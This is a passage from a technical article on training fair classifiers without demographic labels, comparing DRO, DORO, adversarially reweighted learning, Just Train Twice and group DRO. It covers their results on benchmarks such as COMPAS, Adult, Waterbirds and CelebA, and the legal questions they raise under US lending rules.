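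DRO can help more when a model cannot fit both groups at once. Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with a model that fits one number to two groups centred on −1 and 1, where the loss is the distance from that number. With 90% of users in the first group, ordinary training gives roughly −1. DRO gives a number close to 0, which roughly halves the minority's average loss but makes the majority's much higher.

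### The simulation and the autocomplete test

The straight-line example is another case where the model cannot fit both groups perfectly. Hashimoto and colleagues ran it ten times with each training method, using a threshold corresponding to a minimum share of 20%. With ordinary training, the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs, but with DRO, accuracy stayed at about 80%. In a separate test of unequal groups, the minority's accuracy was still 75% when it made up only 1% of the data, far below the share the guarantee covered.

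They also tested DRO on people using an autocomplete system. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the previous one, on 366,361 tweets. African-American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets, and for each mix they trained one model the ordinary way and one with DRO. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks, then retyped ten tweets in either African-American or Standard American English with help from one of the ten systems. Afterwards, the workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system for their own writing.

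The researchers assigned 50 workers to each combination of system and dialect, 1,000 in total, and used their answers to simulate how the user base would change. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention rate from 0.70 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention for Standard American English fell slightly. Workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so their satisfaction did not closely follow the loss the models were trained to minimize.

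The experiment showed that real people noticed the difference, which a simulation could not. But the workers retyped tweets that the researchers had assigned, and many may not have spoken the dialect themselves. They also only said whether they would keep using the system, which may differ from what they would do. DRO used no dialect labels in training, but the researchers needed estimated labels to mix the tweets and compare the groups.

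### Noisy examples look like a minority

DRO gives more weight to examples with high losses. A minority group that the model serves badly has high losses, but so does an example with a wrongly recorded outcome, such as a borrower mistakenly listed as having defaulted. Hashimoto and colleagues recognized this problem but did not solve it.

Zhai and colleagues tested distributionally robust optimization (DRO) on COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend. DRO did worse than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. When they removed the 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, DRO became accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining outcomes, DRO's problems returned, while ordinary training was only slightly affected.

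Their remedy, DORO, sets aside a small fraction of the highest-loss examples in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy for the chi-squared version of each method:

| Task | Ordinary training | DRO | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 69.3% / 68.8% | 67.9% / 67.3% | 69.6% / 69.2% |
| Blond hair in photos (CelebA) | 95.0% / 53.9% | 83.9% / 67.8% | 82.2% / 68.3% |
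| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 92.0% / 64.6% | 90.1% / 65.6% | 90.1% / 67.2% |

On the photos, DRO greatly improved accuracy for the worst-served group, but average accuracy fell by 11 points. On the other two tasks, it helped little or did harm. These figures are more favourable than a company without labels could expect, because Zhai and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings and the final model. They tried several ways of choosing a model without labels and found none satisfactory.

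DORO's filter can also discard the people the method is supposed to protect. The smallest group in the photo dataset made up about 0.8% of the examples, and several experiments filtered out 1%. If the loss had been high enough for everyone in that group, the filter could have removed all of them. Neither DRO nor DORO can distinguish a mislabelled example from a member of a small group for whom the model works badly, because both methods use only the loss.

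*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticizes DORO because its algorithm has no convergence proof and its filter can fail even at a task as simple as estimating an average from contaminated data. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) examines a related method that trains on the worst fraction of losses. It constructs a case with occasional extreme losses in which changing one training example reverses which of two models the method chooses. The case is artificial, but credit and insurance data can also contain extreme losses.

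### The protected group may match no real group

In the 7% example, 45 of the 70 errors concern majority users and 25 concern minority users. If the model is equally confident in all of its errors, DRO gives each of them the same extra weight. Minority users, who make up 10% of the data, then receive 36% of the extra weight. They gain some influence over the model, but most of the extra weight still goes to the majority.

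Wang and colleagues make a similar point about classification in their survey, where the "worst-off group" may consist mostly of misclassified cases with nothing else in common. Hashimoto and colleagues note that philosophers have made the same criticism of Rawls, whose theory concerns an abstract worst-off group instead of actual communities. The objection is weaker when errors are concentrated. If nearly all high losses belonged to people with one accent, DRO would improve the service mainly for them. The guarantee is tightest when everyone in a group has about the same loss, and loosest when a few members have very high losses but the group's average is low.

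Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, trace the problem to the size of the set of reweightings. In their example, one group makes up 20% of the training data, and the developer wants to prepare for any share from 10% to 90%. This requires a radius of at least 1.15 in KL divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. A set that large also contains reweightings that distort the features and outcomes within each group. These distortions determine the worst case, so the resulting limit is of little use for judging what happens when only the groups' shares change.

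### Equal accuracy with unequal approval rates

Even if DRO made a model equally accurate for every group, approval rates could still differ widely. Take four invented groups of 100 loan applicants, with 90% accuracy for each:

| Group | Would repay | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly approved | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 | 5 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 10 | 0 | 50 |

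Groups A and B have different approval rates because their repayment rates differ. Groups C and D repay equally often, but the model's errors favour C and harm D. Wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections count equally toward the error rate, so a limit on that rate does not detect the difference. The impact ratio is 0.50 for B compared with A and 0.71 for D compared with C, both below the four-fifths benchmark that US agencies use in hiring.

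A developer could choose a loss that penalizes wrongful rejections more. This would help group D but would not equalize A and B, and it would not help if the recorded outcomes were biased. If a company trains a hiring model on past decisions that favoured men, the model can be highly accurate for both sexes and still favour men.

Taturyan and colleagues describe the difference in terms of changing populations. If a model approves 80% of one group and 40% of another, the overall approval rate is

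0.8 − 0.4π

where π is the second group's share. The overall rate falls from 76% to 60% as that share rises from 10% to 50%. Demographic parity would keep it constant. DRO limits how much the average loss can rise under such a change, but it does not limit the change in approvals.

Hashimoto and colleagues called DRO "unsuitable" for high-stakes uses such as loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the minorities it protects may differ from the groups that have historically faced discrimination. DRO is better suited to services where most users want the same thing, such as an accurate transcript, and where the main harm is a high error rate.

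### Choosing the minimum share

The developer has to choose α, the minimum group size, without knowing the groups. A large value leaves small groups unprotected, but a small value weakens the guarantee because the model could be wrong about everyone in a small enough group. Groups defined by several traits, such as older women from an ethnic minority, are often that small.

The value of α that gives the guarantee may also perform badly. In Zhai and colleagues' tests on the photo dataset, both versions of DORO reached their best worst-group accuracy at α = 25%. That is about 30 times the smallest group's share of the data, so the guarantee doesn't cover that group.

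Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, suggest estimating a group's share with a survey method called randomized response. Each person flips a coin in private. After tails, they state their sex truthfully. After heads, they flip again and answer "female" for heads and "male" for tails. If β is the share of "female" answers, then

α = 2β − ½

If 30% answer "female", for example, about 10% of the group are women. No single answer reveals much, because anyone may have given it at random. With 1,000 respondents, the estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The method protects privacy but still requires asking people about their sex, so Regulation B's ban probably applies. A US car lender would have to rely on census shares, which may not match its applicants.

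Duchi and Namkoong propose a way to tune DRO without demographic labels. They sort the training data into five equal groups by outcome, such as the size of an insurance claim, and hold back a fifth of each group for testing. They then choose the settings whose worst result across the five test sets is best. This worked well in their simulations, but groups based on outcomes may differ from groups based on race or sex. They suggest that a developer who has a small sample from a badly served population use that instead, but identifying such a sample may require demographic labels. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) extends DRO to models that change the data they later learn from. A developer using this method can either fix the radius in advance or choose it from data.

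### Later methods built on a minimum group size

Training can also minimize the simple counting limit, which is the average of the worst 10% of losses, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). This limit is never higher than the chi-squared one, but minimizing it uses only a tenth of the examples at any moment, and Li and colleagues report that the resulting models perform worse.

Martínez and colleagues' Blind Pareto Fairness is a compromise that gives the hardest examples more weight but lets easy ones still influence the model. According to *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024), the developer sets the size of the worst-off group and a minimum weight for every example. With 1,000 examples, a group size of 10% and a minimum weight of 0.0002, the 100 hardest examples would share 82% of the weight and the other 900 would share 18%.

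If the developer sets the minimum group size below a critical value and the minimum weight is low, training produces a uniform classifier, which gives everyone the same uninformative prediction, such as a 50% chance of repaying. This happens because a very small worst-off group can consist entirely of cases that the model got confidently wrong, so the safest strategy is to avoid confident predictions. Such a model treats all groups equally but is useless, which is an extreme form of levelling down.

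Li and colleagues question the assumption that the examples with the highest losses always deserve the most weight. Their method compares gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model. An example gets more weight if training on it would also reduce the losses of the worst-served fraction, and none if it would increase them. The method needs no validation set with demographic labels, and they report better results than earlier methods on standard fairness datasets. A version of the method also uses the gradients to find and remove outliers. *Grad2Fair* (2026) uses gradients similarly for network data, such as links between users of a social platform, but it aims to reduce bias linked to hidden attributes and does not rely on a minimum group size.

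Wang, Li and colleagues drop the minimum group size. Their method, VFair, makes individual losses as similar as possible without raising the average loss. If everyone had the same loss, every group would too. In their experiments, VFair substantially improved fairness when the model predicted a number, but usually not when it chose between categories. They attribute the difference to accuracy counting each case as simply right or wrong. The result fits Hu and colleagues' analysis and is discouraging for yes-or-no decisions such as loan approval.

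Taturyan and colleagues avoid the overly large set of reweightings by allowing only those that change the groups' shares. This also lets their method control gaps in approval rates, and the finished model does not need an applicant's demographic label. But the weight of each training example depends on the person's group, so the developer needs demographic labels for the training data.

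## Adversarially reweighted learning: finding groups through clustered errors

DRO cannot distinguish people whose outcomes were recorded wrongly from members of a badly served group. Lahoti and colleagues at Google Research developed adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) to tell the two apart by where the errors fall. If a credit model often predicts default for people from one postcode who in fact repaid their loans, the errors share a pattern that a second model can learn, whereas isolated recording mistakes have no such pattern.

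Lahoti and colleagues designed ARL for companies that cannot use demographic labels in training or in decisions. They cite the GDPR's conditions on collecting such data and Regulation B's ban on asking applicants about race and sex. They assume that ordinary features and recorded outcomes together contain information about the missing labels. ARL therefore relies on the same proxies that defeat attempts to make a model blind to demographics.

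### One round of training

ARL trains two models in turn. The learner makes the predictions the company wants. The adversary takes each training example's features and recorded outcome and gives the example a score between 0 and 1, which determines its weight. The learner minimizes the weighted loss and the adversary maximizes it:

min over θ of max over φ of Σ over i of [ λ(xᵢ, yᵢ) × loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) ]

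Here h is the learner, with parameters θ; φ stands for the adversary's parameters; and x and y are an example's features and outcome. The weight λ comes from the adversary's score f:

λ(xᵢ, yᵢ) = 1 + n × f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ over j of f(xⱼ, yⱼ)

where n is the number of examples. Without some limit, the adversary could raise the loss forever by multiplying every weight. This formula fixes the average weight at 2, and the added 1 keeps every example in play.

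Take ten invented past borrowers from two postcodes, East and West. The learner wrongly expects people in West to default.

| Borrowers | Number | Loss before | Score | Weight | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, repaid | 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| East, defaulted | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| West, repaid | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

The scores add up to 2.0, so a West borrower's weight is 1 + 10 × 0.5 / 2.0 = 3.5. The learner then changes its parameters to reduce the weighted loss, which falls from 14.3 to 13.2. The ordinary average loss rises from 0.52 to 0.54, so ordinary training would not have made this change. In the next round, the adversary adjusts its scores to the new losses, and the two models keep taking turns until the results settle. The company can then discard the adversary, because the learner needs only an applicant's ordinary features.

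### Why scattered errors get little weight

A group is computationally identifiable if some function in a chosen family, such as simple linear rules, outputs 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. The function may use the recorded outcome as well as the features. Lahoti and colleagues take the idea from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' (2017) work on multicalibration. ARL can help a group only if the adversary can approximate such a function.

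Suppose 1,000 examples fall into ten regions of 100, and the model makes 50 errors. An adversary that scores one region 1 and the others 0 gives that region a weight of 11 and the rest a weight of 1. If all 50 errors lie in the chosen region, the weighted error rate is 50 × 11 / 2,000, or 27.5%. If each region contains five errors, the rate stays at 5% whatever weights the adversary gives the regions. DRO uses only the losses and can pick out the 50 errors in either case.

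The distinction depends on keeping the adversary simple. A flexible neural network could learn to single out individual examples, and ARL would then behave much like DRO. Lahoti and colleagues got their best results with a linear adversary, which they attribute to their small datasets. One conference reviewer wondered whether more complex adversaries were just finding outliers. Another asked for theoretical guarantees, which ARL lacks. Unlike DRO, it sets no limit on any group's average loss.

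Errors in recorded outcomes can also cluster. If police arrest people in one district more often for the same conduct, the wrong outcomes will be concentrated in the same postcode, and a linear adversary can find them. It would then give those records more weight, making the learner fit the biased records more closely.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration use the same idea of identifiable groups but set standards for testing a finished model. Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction to match the average outcome, within a tolerance, for every group that a chosen family of functions can identify. Multicalibration also requires them to match at each level of predicted risk. Suppose a model gives half of a group a 5% risk of default and the other half a 15% risk, but 10% of each half defaults. The averages agree at 10%, so the model is multiaccurate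 for this group, but it is not multicalibrated.

These methods usually assume that the protected attributes are among the recorded features. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) drops that assumption and uses proxies for the true groups to derive upper limits on a model's violations for those groups. Correcting the model until it meets the standard for the proxy groups lowers those limits. A lender with only estimates of race could therefore report a worst-case violation, which ARL does not provide.

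### Results on income, bar exam and rearrest data

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on three public datasets. Adult has 40,701 US census records, from which the model predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. The law school data record whether each of 27,479 students passed the bar exam. COMPAS records whether police rearrested each of 7,215 defendants within two years. The researchers removed race and sex from the data and used them only to compare results for Black and white men and women. They chose the settings by overall performance, without demographic labels, and averaged the results of ten runs.

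The measure was AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the lowest AUC of any group:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO, original tuning | DRO, tuned for overall AUC | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law school | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL beat DRO on all three datasets and beat ordinary training on two. On those two, its overall AUC also rose by about one point. On COMPAS, the lowest AUC fell by 1.6 points. The researchers call this no notable difference, although the drop is twice the size of the law school gain.

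In the detailed Adult results, AUC for Black women rose from 0.875 to 0.942, while AUC for white men barely moved, from 0.879 to 0.881. This left white men as the group with the lowest AUC. Under max-min fairness, they are the group to help next, which may not be what a company concerned about discrimination wants.

The researchers also compared ARL with a simpler method that uses demographic labels to weight each group in inverse proportion to its size. For the worst-served group, ARL did slightly better on Adult (0.881 against 0.876), clearly better on the law school data (0.798 against 0.772), and worse on COMPAS (0.658 against 0.679). Another method, which narrows gaps in false positive rates, did better than ARL on the law school data (0.805) but worse on the other two datasets.

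Some of ARL's gain on Adult may have little to do with demographic groups. Only 23% of people in that dataset earn over $50,000, and the adversary gave high weights to all of them, including those the learner already classified correctly. When the researchers gave the adversary race and sex but hid the outcome, AUC for the smallest group was 0.879, close to the result of ordinary training. Adding the outcome raised it to 0.907. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving more weight to high earners, the rarer class, which a developer could also do directly.

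### Why the method failed on COMPAS

Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the groups in COMPAS are hard to identify. They trained a linear model to predict race and sex from the other features and the outcome:

| Predicted attribute | Adult | Law school | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 90% correct | 94% | 61% |
| Sex | 84% | 58% | 78% |

The pattern for race fits the explanation, but accuracy is weak evidence because most people in both Adult and the law school data are white. In a dataset where 90% of people are white, a model that always guesses "white" is right 90% of the time. AUC, or accuracy for each race separately, would be a better test.

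A reviewer of Lahoti and colleagues' paper found the result worrying because racial bias in criminal records and arrests is well known. If race can't be identified in this data, the groups that matter may also be impossible to identify in many other applications. The meta-review, which summarizes the referees' views for the conference, called an explanation "of critical importance", and Lahoti and colleagues had to address the issue before publication. The published paper adds only that COMPAS probably contains some demographic signal, but too little to predict groups well.

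Wrong outcomes are the other suspected cause. The researchers flipped a random share of the outcomes in Adult and measured AUC for women. With up to 20% of outcomes flipped, ARL and DRO performed almost equally. Beyond that, DRO's AUC fell sharply, while ARL's fell less. DRO's minimum group size was 20%, which probably explains the threshold, because wrong outcomes above that share can fill the whole worst-off group. Random flips are also the kind of noise that ARL handles best, and the experiment did not test mistakes that depend on where someone lives.

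ARL beat both DRO and ordinary training at every share of women the researchers tested, including when women were scarce in the training data. This is a realistic advantage for a company whose customers are mostly from one group, provided the outcomes are reliable.

### What other researchers found

Two later papers reran ARL alongside ordinary training. The table gives scores in percent, with ordinary training first and ARL second:

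| Rerun | Dataset | Measure | Worst group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Adult | Accuracy | 80.2 / 80.1 | 84.7 / 84.6 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Law school | Accuracy | 74.5 / 74.8 | 85.6 / 85.3 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | COMPAS | Accuracy | 63.2 / 63.3 | 66.7 / 66.7 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | CelebA photos | Accuracy | 89.8 / 89.8 | 92.8 / 93.3 |
| Luo and colleagues | COMPAS | AUC | 41.1 / 44.3 | 64.3 / 56.2 |
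| Luo and colleagues | Insurance claims | AUC | 48.3 / 48.9 | 73.3 / 68.8 |
| Luo and colleagues | Hospital records | Top-20 accuracy | 19.3 / 19.6 | 24.6 / 22.8 |

Wang, Li and colleagues, who developed VFair, found that ARL had almost no effect. On Adult, its predictions matched those of ordinary training 97% of the time, and it took almost twice as long to train on the law school data. Their design made a large effect unlikely. They stopped training ARL when its average loss was closest to that of ordinary training, because they wanted to compare methods that do not harm overall performance. They also measured accuracy, which can stay the same even when a model gets better at ranking people.

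Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*, made the opposite choice and stopped training when results for the worst-served group no longer improved on validation data. This favours that group and requires demographic labels for the validation data. ARL then raised the worst-served group's AUC on COMPAS by 3 points, to 44%, but lowered the overall AUC by 8 points. At 44%, the model still ranked people in that group worse than chance would.

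Neither rerun reproduces the original finding that ARL improves both the worst-served group and the average, but because of differences in measures and stopping rules, they do not refute it either. ARL's large lead over DRO also looks uncertain. DRO did much worse than ARL in Wang, Li and colleagues' tests on Adult, but in Luo and colleagues' tests the two never differed by more than 0.2 points for the worst-served group. TomFrederik's *Reproducibility Project* provides an independent implementation, covering the three original datasets and images, that could be used for further checks.

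### Successors that smooth the weights or distrust the outcomes

Luo and colleagues keep the two-player game but change how the adversary sets weights. For each example they calculate a gradient, here the learner's internal representation of the example multiplied by the size of the learner's error on it. They connect examples with similar gradients and make each example's weight depend on its neighbours' weights. An outlier can no longer get a very high weight if its neighbours have low weights.

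The new method raised the worst group's score to 44.9% on COMPAS, 50.3% on the insurance claims and 20.5% on the hospital records, which is 0.5 to 1.4 points higher than ARL. Its overall performance was also slightly better than ARL's, but still below ordinary training. When the researchers changed 10% of the outcomes, their method deteriorated less than its rivals, some of which fell below ordinary training. But the "protected" groups in the insurance data come from four anonymous variables that the researchers picked by a statistical test, so we can learn little about race or sex from that result.

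Another criticism is that ARL and DRO measure error against recorded outcomes, which may themselves be biased. Ni, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, trained a simple model on COMPAS without race and sorted its predictions by confidence. The gaps between Black and white defendants in four error and success rates were at most 13 points for predictions below 60% confidence, and 35 to 37 points for those above 80%. If the model learned these confident predictions from biased records, many of them will match the recorded outcomes. Those predictions will have low loss, so neither ARL nor DRO will give them extra weight.

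Their method, Reckoner, starts one network on the high-confidence examples and another on the low-confidence ones. The second network briefly learns from the first one's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes, and the first then moves its parameters partly towards the second's. Reckoner also adds adjustable noise to the features. The table compares it with ARL on an updated version of Adult and on COMPAS, where lower gaps are better:

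| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | ARL | 65.3% | 23.0 points | 25.4 points |
| COMPAS | Reckoner | 64.9% | 17.5 points | 20.7 points |
| New Adult | ARL | 85.4% | 11.8 points | 13.1 points |
| New Adult | Reckoner | 85.4% | 5.8 points | 9.8 points |

Ni and colleagues acknowledge that ARL was not built to meet parity criteria, and they did not include ordinary training for comparison. It is also unclear how much the exchange between the two networks contributes. On New Adult, a version with the noise but without the exchange had an even smaller equalized odds gap, 4.8 points. On COMPAS, the full method was only slightly better than either part alone.

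### Is it lawful to learn from proxies?

Careful US lenders screen out features that correlate strongly with race, but ARL needs such features to find badly served groups. If a lender removed every proxy for race, the adversary would have no way to identify racial groups. Lenders therefore have to decide which of the two approaches to compliance they can better defend.

The case for ARL starts with the fact that no person or model assigns a race to anyone. The adversary weights past records by how badly the learner predicts them, and the finished model applies one formula to every applicant. The company asks no forbidden questions, so Regulation B's ban on collection does not apply. Its purpose in reweighting can be ordinary accuracy, and the extra weight goes to any cluster of errors, whichever group it contains. The reweighting happens before the model scores any applicant, so it also resembles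 the advance design that the Supreme Court allowed in *Ricci*.

However, ARL helps a racial group only to the extent that the adversary can infer who belongs to it. Lipton and colleagues' objection to hiring models that infer sex from other features therefore also applies to ARL. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's view of racial balancing, a company that adopted ARL specifically to help Black applicants, and recorded that purpose, would give a plaintiff useful evidence.

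The first argument seems stronger for ARL in its original form. The method aims for accurate predictions, not equal approval rates, and a more accurate model can approve fewer minority applicants, as Coots and colleagues' corrected credit model did, so a charge of racial balancing would be hard to sustain. The weights could still cause trouble in court. If Black borrowers averaged a weight of 3 and white borrowers 1.5, the company would want to show that the difference came from prediction errors alone, which would require demographic labels or estimates.

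Some successors to adversarially reweighted learning are more legally exposed. Luo and colleagues note that US health privacy rules also limit attempts to infer sensitive attributes, yet they recommend using gradients because gradients represent demographic groups better than ordinary features do. In the EU, a file that used gradients to sort patients by probable ethnicity could itself be special category data. A weight alone is harder to classify, because a high weight may only mean that the model predicted badly for that person.

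*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) goes further with a method that learns how to divide people into groups and gives each group its own model. The goal is for each group to do at least as well with its own model as with a shared model or another group's. In the paper's experiments, every group met both standards. But the system must sort each new applicant into a group before making a decision. If those groups largely matched racial ones, two applicants could get different decisions because the system had in effect classified them by race. That would be much closer to disparate treatment than reweighting old records is.

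## Just Train Twice and the labels still used to choose a model

Adversarially reweighted learning adjusts its weights throughout training. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) proposed a simpler method in *Just Train Twice* (JTT). The method trains an ordinary model, finds the examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on them. Neither round of training uses demographic labels, but Liu and colleagues used them to choose the method's settings, and its advantage disappeared when the settings were chosen without them.

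### Train, collect the errors, train again

JTT has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the error set, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Make λ copies of each example in the error set and keep one copy of every other example.
4. Train a new model on the enlarged dataset in the ordinary way.

The second model therefore minimizes

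λ × Σ over the error set of loss + Σ over all other examples of loss

For the service that makes 45 errors on 900 majority users and 25 on 100 minority users, setting λ = 20 gives an enlarged dataset of 70 × 20 + 930 = 2,330 examples. Minority users account for 25 × 20 + 75 = 575 of them, so their share rises from 10% to about 25%.

The first round has to be short, because a large neural network eventually fits almost every training example, leaving the error set nearly empty. But it also has to be long enough for the errors to be informative. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photos, JTT worked best when the first round lasted 40 to 60 passes through the training data.

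Waterbirds shows why errors can reveal a neglected group. Its creators pasted waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training photos. A network tends to learn this shortcut first and then misclassifies the photos where it fails. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate what share of the errors comes from such photos:

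share = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) ]

Here ρ is the share of examples that the shortcut classifies correctly, and ε is how often the model departs from the shortcut. With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, 72% of the first model's errors are examples where the shortcut fails. Liu and colleagues' measurements imply about 46%, because their first model also misclassified many waterbirds on water. Waterbirds on either background make up only 23% of the photos.

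Even an impure error set can be useful. When Liu and colleagues replaced each error with a random example from the same group, accuracy for the worst-served group barely fell, from 86.7% to 86.0%. So JTT seems to work by changing the mix of groups, and the particular examples matter little. But it shares a weakness with DRO. Examples with wrongly recorded outcomes also end up in the error set and get extra weight, as Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*.

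### Which benchmark groups are demographic

Researchers usually compare these methods on a few public datasets:

| Benchmark | What the model predicts | What defines the groups | Demographic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Bird type and background | No |
| CelebA | Whether a celebrity has blond hair | Hair colour and sex | Yes |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Toxicity and the identity mentioned, such as Black or Muslim | Partly |
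| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | The answer and the presence of words such as "never" | No |
| CheXpert | Findings in chest X-rays | Patient attributes such as race and sex | Yes |

CivilComments groups comments by whom they mention, not by who wrote them. Only CelebA and CheXpert group people by their own attributes, and neither concerns loans or jobs. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adds two sets of hospital records, which are closer to the tabular data a lender uses. GRACE covers heart patients, grouped by age and sex, and MIMIC-IV covers intensive care patients, grouped by race and sex.

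Several of the benchmarks define groups by both the attribute and the correct answer, so blond men are one group and other men another. A lender could likewise treat Black applicants who would repay as a group. Its worst-group accuracy would then measure wrongful rejections separately from wrongful approvals, while an overall error rate for Black applicants would combine them.

### Group DRO, the comparison that uses every label

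Liu and colleagues compared JTT with group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Group DRO trains the model to minimize the average loss of whichever named group currently has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of [ average loss in group g ]

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but the trained model doesn't need labels to make predictions. Because group DRO protects only the named groups, it avoids the arbitrary sets of hard examples that dominate training in DRO without labels.

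Group labels alone are not enough. When a network fits every training example, every group's training loss is close to zero, so minimizing the largest one, as group DRO does, has little effect. On CelebA, group DRO with standard settings had 100% training accuracy in the worst-served group but only 41.1% on new photos, the same as ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on large model weights raised group DRO's accuracy on new photos to 86.7%, while ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 37.8%.

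The table gives Liu and colleagues' results, with average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 93.3% / 86.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 88.0% / 81.1% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 78.6% / 72.6% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% / 57.4% | 91.1% / 69.3% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

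On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. It lowered average accuracy on CelebA by 7.6 points. The CivilComments result is weaker evidence about groups than it seems, because balancing toxic and non-toxic comments alone does about as well as group DRO.

### What happens when the validation labels go

All of these figures depend on labelled validation data, which developers hold back from training and use to compare settings. JTT's settings include the length of the first round, the value of λ and the strength of the penalty on large weights. Liu and colleagues chose the combination with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation data, which they could calculate only with group labels. They then repeated the choice using average accuracy, which needs none:

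| Method | Waterbirds, chosen with labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, chosen with labels | CelebA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| DRO on the worst fraction of losses | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

Learning from Failure is an earlier method that trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one. All three methods avoid group labels in training, but each lost at least 13 points of worst-group accuracy when models were chosen by average accuracy instead of with group labels. JTT lost 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA, more than its advantage over ordinary training when both were tuned with labels. Choosing by average accuracy tends to favour longer training and weaker penalties, which suit the majority.

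When group labels are missing, average accuracy is a poor way to choose a model, and later studies use a better one. *Change is Hard* (2023) selects models by worst-class accuracy, which is the accuracy for whichever recorded outcome the model predicts least well. A lender could calculate it by measuring accuracy separately for past borrowers who repaid and those who defaulted, then taking the lower figure.

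Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy can help JTT, but it does not make JTT reliable. When Gourabathina and colleagues retested JTT this way, its worst-group accuracy was 71.2% on Waterbirds, only 2 points above ordinary training, and 48.3% on CelebA, 9 points below. On CheXpert, JTT scored 60.4% against 41.7% for ordinary training, but on the heart patients in GRACE, it scored 67.2% against 93.3%. Tuning with group labels raised JTT's score on GRACE to 90.2%, still below ordinary training.

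Other work also suggests that group labels matter when choosing settings. In an experiment in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), choosing a setting without group labels raised average accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 12.6 points, compared with a matched run. The paper concludes that anyone aiming for worst-group accuracy needs group labels or a justified proxy for them. Using group labels in training also makes results less sensitive to the choice of settings. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that the five best runs differed less for methods that used group information.

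### Results in 2025 and 2026, by where labels enter

The phrase "no training labels" now covers quite different methods. Some use labelled validation data only to choose settings, while others also fit part of the model to it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced a method of the second kind, deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the network's final layer on labelled validation data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, retrain the final layer for several versions of a network and keep the best.

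A few methods use no group labels to train or select a model. Cross-risk minimization (XRM) trains two networks on separate halves of the data and uses their confident mistakes on each other's half to infer groups. Developers can then run group DRO on the inferred groups. MARLA, from Gourabathina and colleagues, starts with an ordinary model and looks for patterns in its internal representation where errors concentrate. It then learns a small correction restricted to those patterns. In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) retrain the final layer with more weight on misclassified examples about which the model is uncertain.

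The last four columns of the table give worst-group accuracy in percent:

| Method | Labels in training | Labels in refitting the last layer | Labels in choosing settings | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | No | Yes | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 | – |
| ProME | No | Yes | Yes | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 | – |
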